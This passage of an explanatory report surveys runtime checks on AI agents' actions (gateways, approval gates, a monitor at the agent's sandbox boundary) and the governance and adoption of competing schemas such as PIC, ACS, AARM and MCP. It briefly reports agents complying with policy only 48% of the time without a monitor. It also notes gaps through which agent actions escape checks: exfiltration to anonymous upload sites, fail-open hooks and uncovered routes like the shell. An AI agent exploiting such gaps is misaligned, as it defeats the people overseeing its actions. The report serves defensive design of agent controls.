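The resource can also do the checking itself. In one mode of Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway issues a short-lived token for the approved call, and the resource confirms that the token matches the call and is unused. Faramesh's tests relied on a tool that made a similar check. Most existing services would need changes to do the same.

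Some harmful actions need no credentials. An agent could post a confidential file to a public website that accepts anonymous uploads, so the company also has to control the agent's network access. *Kairos* (2026) places a monitor at the boundary of the agent's isolated machine, where all data enters and leaves. The monitor can hold file changes in a staging area and delay messages to outsiders until it has a decision. Khan repairs the approval problem with a separate gate that also holds the neighbouring action until a person decides. The gate blocked every failure Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about one millisecond to each change, but only on the condition that every side effect passes through it.

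A check this close to the resource has the same weakness as AARM's kernel monitor, which is hard to bypass but has little information about the action. A card company, for example, can't tell that the third $90 purchase breaks the $250 daily limit if the agent paid for the first two with a different card. To enforce the limit, the company using the agent would need to keep the running total at its own gateway and make sure the agent couldn't use either card without going through that gateway.

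## Whether separate frameworks will adopt a common schema

A company can enforce a $250 limit at its own gateway with a record format that nobody else uses. Many companies run one or two agents, control the systems those agents act on, and need a check that works now. They would gain little from the effort of adopting a common schema, so runtime makers have little reason to adopt one quickly.

### The case for waiting

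Standards already exist for much of what a check needs. OAuth is the usual way for a user to let one program act for them on another service. Since 2023, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests has let a program request permission for one particular payment, with the amount and recipient in separate fields. Under the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification, a program requests a decision from a policy engine by naming a subject, action, resource and context. A bank that supports both would gain little from another way to describe the same payment.

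Native hooks also work. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% of the time with a monitor outside the model. That improvement comes from having a check at all, so a team can seek it with the hooks it already has, without sharing a format with other runtimes.

Different fields of work also need different facts. A payment record needs a currency, a `git push` needs the repository's visibility, and a change to a patient's treatment needs a dose. A single schema for all of them would be either very long or so general that the important facts would end up in a free-form field, where each runtime names them differently.

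The most serious objection is that an early standard may lock in the wrong design. If several frameworks had adopted PIC in February 2026, their verifier would have accepted the agent's own trust labels by default. Mih and Sokolov could withdraw a faulty canonicalization rule in August because only their reference implementation used it. Both projects could correct their mistakes easily because few others depended on them.

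In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026) estimates that agentic AI is roughly two years old. Surtani is chief technology officer of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source projects for agents. By contrast, when a similar foundation for cloud software started in 2015, its first project was Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers and drew on a decade of experience with an earlier system, Borg.

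### The price of delay

Errico published AARM early for the opposite reason. If the market settles on proprietary approaches first, customers build their rules, logs and audits around them, and changing supplier becomes expensive. Buyers can then no longer choose a verifier separately from a runtime. Errico also doubts that existing access control is enough, since it evaluates fixed attributes and doesn't track the agent's earlier actions in the session. AuthZEN's context field could carry that history, but somebody would still have to define its contents, as with the snapshot in ACS.

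Events so far fit part of this prediction. Cursor and Copilot both accept hooks written for Claude Code, so other companies are adopting Anthropic's format. That reduces fragmentation, but it leaves those companies dependent on Anthropic, which can rename a field or change a default without consulting them. A customer with hundreds of rules in that format would then have to update the rules to match.

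AARM addresses the fear of freezing a bad design by specifying what a system must do, but not how. Errico compares this approach with zero trust and with SIEM, software that collects and analyses security logs. In both cases, vendors built products to fit an existing definition.

Resilient Cyber lists six core and three extended requirements in AARM. The first core requirement rules out any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy. By default, Claude Code and Cursor let a call through when a hook crashes, so an integration that relied on those defaults would appear not to meet this requirement. A buyer could put the requirement in a contract without waiting for anyone to agree on field names.

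This approach gives up some portability in return. AARM requires a signed receipt to include the tool, the parameters, the identities involved and the decision, among other things. Two vendors could meet that requirement with different field names, so a program that reads one vendor's receipts would need an adapter for the other's. Early agreement therefore seems safer for behaviour, such as blocking an action when the check breaks, than for impact classes, which developers still interpret differently.

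Waiting can also make the politics harder. Surtani gives the example of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two projects for following a request through a software system. They eventually merged, and Surtani blames the pain of the merger on governance, not technology, concluding that neutral governance is much easier to set up early than to add later. Surtani's foundation recruits young projects, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But PIC, ACS and AARM already have separate owners and overlapping aims, and any later merger would face the same difficulty.

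### Who pays and who gains

The maker of a runtime bears the first burden of adopting a common schema. Its engineers must write the adapter, update it when either side changes, and make the runtime hold each action until the verdict arrives. Its support staff hear from users when the verifier blocks legitimate work. The delay was small in the speed tests of Faramesh and the Open Agent Passport, but those tests don't measure engineers' time, which is probably the larger burden.

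PIC adds another cost because the agent has to produce the proposal. Without spaces, the tool name and arguments for the $500 payment take 46 characters, and the full proposal takes about 500, including a real 88-character signature. If the model writes all of this, it produces perhaps 150 extra tokens, the word fragments that model companies charge for. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, that costs less than half a cent.

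The cost of the extra text hardly matters for a $500 payment, but the user has to wait for that text. A model may also copy one character of the signature wrongly, which would make the verifier block a valid payment. Developers can prevent this error by having ordinary code attach the signature. ACS and AARM avoid the extra output altogether, but someone has to write the code that collects the facts.

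A common schema mostly benefits people other than the runtime makers who would have to adopt it. A verifier maker can sell to users of every runtime that supports the schema, and a security team can write a rule once and audit it in one place. A runtime maker gains only if customers prefer runtimes that support the schema, and that support also makes it easier for those customers to leave.

The endorsements on Microsoft's reference page for ACS fit this pattern. The June 2026 copy has statements from eleven companies, most of which sell security or monitoring products. CrewAI is the only one presented as the maker of an agent framework. Its open-source lead wants guardrails to be declarative, portable and independent of any single vendor. A smaller framework maker may have a stronger reason to join than a large one, because supporting a shared control layer can take less work than building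 its own and persuading each customer's security team to accept it.

Companies have a stronger incentive to adopt a common schema for payments than for actions in general. A merchant or bank that can't show that a customer authorised a purchase may have to bear the loss, so the companies that would pay for an adapter also benefit from the record. They already cooperate through card networks, too. Both facts help explain how Google and Mastercard could bring their designs to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, while developers of general action records were still looking for a standards body to host their work.

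### PIC's search for a foundation

A framework maker may hesitate to depend on a format that a competitor or a single person controls. A foundation can reduce this risk by holding the project on behalf of several organisations. The PIC project sought a foundation to host it within three months of its first commit on 8 January 2026.

On 27 March, Salvadori asked the Apache Incubator, where new projects prepare to join the Apache Software Foundation, whether PIC might be a future candidate, without claiming that it was ready. JB (2026) sent a friendly reply but made no commitment. JB had not yet read enough to understand the project, but explained that the Incubator accepts unfinished projects and helps them develop and grow a community. JB added that overlap with another Apache project would be acceptable if each had its own community.

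The lack of a broad community was also the obstacle at the Agentic AI Foundation, which did not accept PIC. The project had one listed committer, and the foundation said it looks for maintainers from several organisations and named production users. PIC then applied to LF AI & Data, another part of the Linux Foundation.

PIC Standard's self-assessment shows why a foundation would ask for more maintainers. It describes a single-maintainer project with a plan in case Salvadori can no longer run it. A sealed envelope holds the account recovery codes, and a non-technical family member would pass control to a technical successor. The licence also lets anyone continue from a copy of the code. The plan is careful for a small project, but a framework maker that built PIC into its product would rely on one person for security fixes, which the project provides only for its latest minor release.

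PIC also needs framework support to attract users, and it needs users to attract framework support. The project built its integrations for LangGraph, MCP and OpenClaw itself. As of the v0.5.0 notes, it was still looking for framework authors to build native integrations, and it listed case studies and an audit as future work.

The Agentic AI Foundation has since made it easier for projects to join. Surtani announced a Sandbox phase on 1 September 2026 because the old requirements of wide production use and diverse maintainers excluded sound but new projects. A project can now enter with a working implementation, a named active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case for why it should exist. It gets basic infrastructure and a neutral home, but no funding or marketing.

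PIC appears to meet these conditions, but the next phase, Growth, would be much harder to reach. It requires production use by two unaffiliated organisations, six months of commits from at least two organisations, and a growth plan that a member of the technical committee accepts. A Sandbox project has twelve months to apply for Growth before the committee opens a discussion about archiving it. If PIC entered the Sandbox on 1 November 2026, a second organisation would have to start contributing by about May 2027.

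### A specification with a large owner

ACS, by contrast, has engineers, software kits in four languages and well-known partners, but they are centred on one company. When Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April, it said agent governance was too important for any single vendor to control. It hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation and was talking to the agentic AI community at OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

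ACS became part of that toolkit in June. Microsoft's reference page from that month describes ACS as "AGT-owned source", where AGT is the toolkit. The toolkit's version differs from the original specification, for example in its `transform` verdict and its section on human approval. A manifest written for one may therefore not work with the other, even though both come from Microsoft.

The toolkit's open licence lets other companies copy and change the code, but it doesn't give them a vote on the next version. In its appeal for new projects, the Agentic AI Foundation says many projects are "technically open but effectively controlled by one organization" and treats this as a liability for anything other than a product. Microsoft's competitors would have good reason to agree. A company that already builds on Foundry may care less about Microsoft's control than about its ability to keep the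 software working.

Microsoft has also backed TRACE, a specification with a neutral host. The Linux Foundation took it in on 25 August 2026, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII. TRACE concerns evidence about an agent's runtime that hardware can attest, so it belongs with the approvals and capsules that travel with an action and doesn't replace the policy input in ACS. TRACE arrived with five supporters, in contrast to PIC's applications, but that support doesn't show that the companies' products will use the format.

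### Security bodies, the IETF and governments

AARM moved to a foundation sooner. Vanta donated it to the CSAI Foundation, part of the Cloud Security Alliance, which adopted it on 29 April 2026 as one of two flagship specifications. The other, the Agentic Trust Framework, covers identity and governance. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, some implementations already conform to AARM, which suggests that the requirements are practical. However, the newsletter's author co-leads AARM, so the report isn't independent. A security body also has more influence over buyers of security products than over the engineers who build runtimes.

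Several IETF drafts overlap. For example, those from Schrock, Thallapelly, and Etcheverry and Ives propose competing action identifiers. When an IETF working group adopts a draft, it takes over the document and decides on later changes. Schrock's Action Evidence Boundary, Mih's capsule and the drafts by Sato, Krausz and Bu were all still individual proposals in their latest listings, which means no working group had adopted them.

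PIC also plans to submit its own draft to the IETF. The roadmap in PIC Standard schedules the submission alongside v1.0.0, after the planned TypeScript verifier. This order is sensible because a second verifier could expose ambiguous rules before other developers depend on them. The project has postponed any larger governance arrangements until after v1.0.0.

A government could change the incentives by requiring a format or buying only products that support it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols but does not oblige any runtime maker to adopt one. NIST could still influence adoption indirectly, because organisations often copy its guidance into their contracts and security policies.

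### Why the Model Context Protocol spread

Supporters of a common schema can point to the success of MCP. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and other companies, including competitors, adopted it. According to TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)*, it then became a founding project of the AAIF, alongside Block's agent goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. Four months after its launch, the AAIF had 188 member organisations, including AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

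Competitors combined their designs in the first official extension to MCP. MCP Apps, released on 26 January 2026, lets a tool return an interactive form or chart inside a conversation. OpenAI's Apps SDK and a community project called MCP-UI already did something similar, and OpenAI and Anthropic based a single standard on both. The Agentic AI Foundation credits MCP's neutral governance with making this possible. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code were among the first to adopt the standard.

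The two companies had an incentive that a safety schema doesn't offer. A user who connects a calendar through MCP can immediately do something new, and the calendar company reaches every client that supports the protocol. A user whose agent gains a verifier sees no difference at best, and a refusal or a delay at worst. The verifier helps by preventing losses, a benefit that is difficult to advertise.

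MCP is also useful when adoption is partial. If a company connects only its calendar, the calendar still works. A check that covers only the calendar leaves the agent's shell open, so it may protect little until the company covers the other routes to the same data. Adapter mistakes are also harder to notice than a broken MCP connection, which usually produces an error. An adapter that chooses the wrong impact class can silently let a deletion through.

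The schema for action records could instead become an MCP extension, as interactive forms did. PIC already has an integration of this kind, and the companies that would need to cooperate already belong to the same foundation. But such an extension wouldn't cover built-in tools that don't use MCP, such as the shell in Anthropic's Managed Agents.

### Support, adapters and production use

Announcements of support can make a format appear more established than it is. A company may endorse the idea, ship an adapter that customers can install, or use the format for real work, and each takes more commitment than the one before.

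Two of the eleven statements about ACS, from Zscaler and Bigspin, don't mention it. Zscaler describes its own security products, and Bigspin praises something called AgentShield. CrewAI supports the direction of the specification but doesn't mention a finished adapter. Aviatrix and KPMG refer to their experience in a private preview. This is evidence of a trial, but neither statement gives the number of agents or describes an action that ACS stopped.

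Microsoft has moved faster with its own products. In April, it promised developers on the supported frameworks that they could add the toolkit by installing a package and writing a few lines of configuration. By 19 August, it had a guide, *Build a SAFE Agent on Microsoft Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026), on using ACS to enforce an agent's scope, the flow of its data and the escalation of its decisions. This is working software, but it comes from the company that owns the specification and sells the platform.

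The table gives the steward of each scheme and the strongest evidence of its use, with dates where the sources supply them.

| Scheme | Steward | Strongest evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PIC | Its founder (June 2026) | Working integrations that the project built itself |
| ACS | Microsoft (June 2026) | Partners' trials in a private preview (reported June 2026) |
| AARM | CSAI Foundation (since 29 April 2026) | A co-lead's report of conforming implementations |
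| Open Agent Passport | APort | Integrations that its founder lists as in production |
| Agent Authorization Envelope | Its author, as an individual IETF draft | The author's report of a system in production since March 2026 |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance (since April 2026) | AP2 version 0.2 released with the contribution (April 2026) |

Most of this evidence comes from people who built or lead the scheme in question. Better evidence of adoption would be a runtime maker shipping and maintaining an adapter for a format it doesn't control, and a named customer using that adapter to block real actions. If a second runtime maker also shipped and maintained an adapter for that format, the customer could test whether its policy still worked after switching runtimes.
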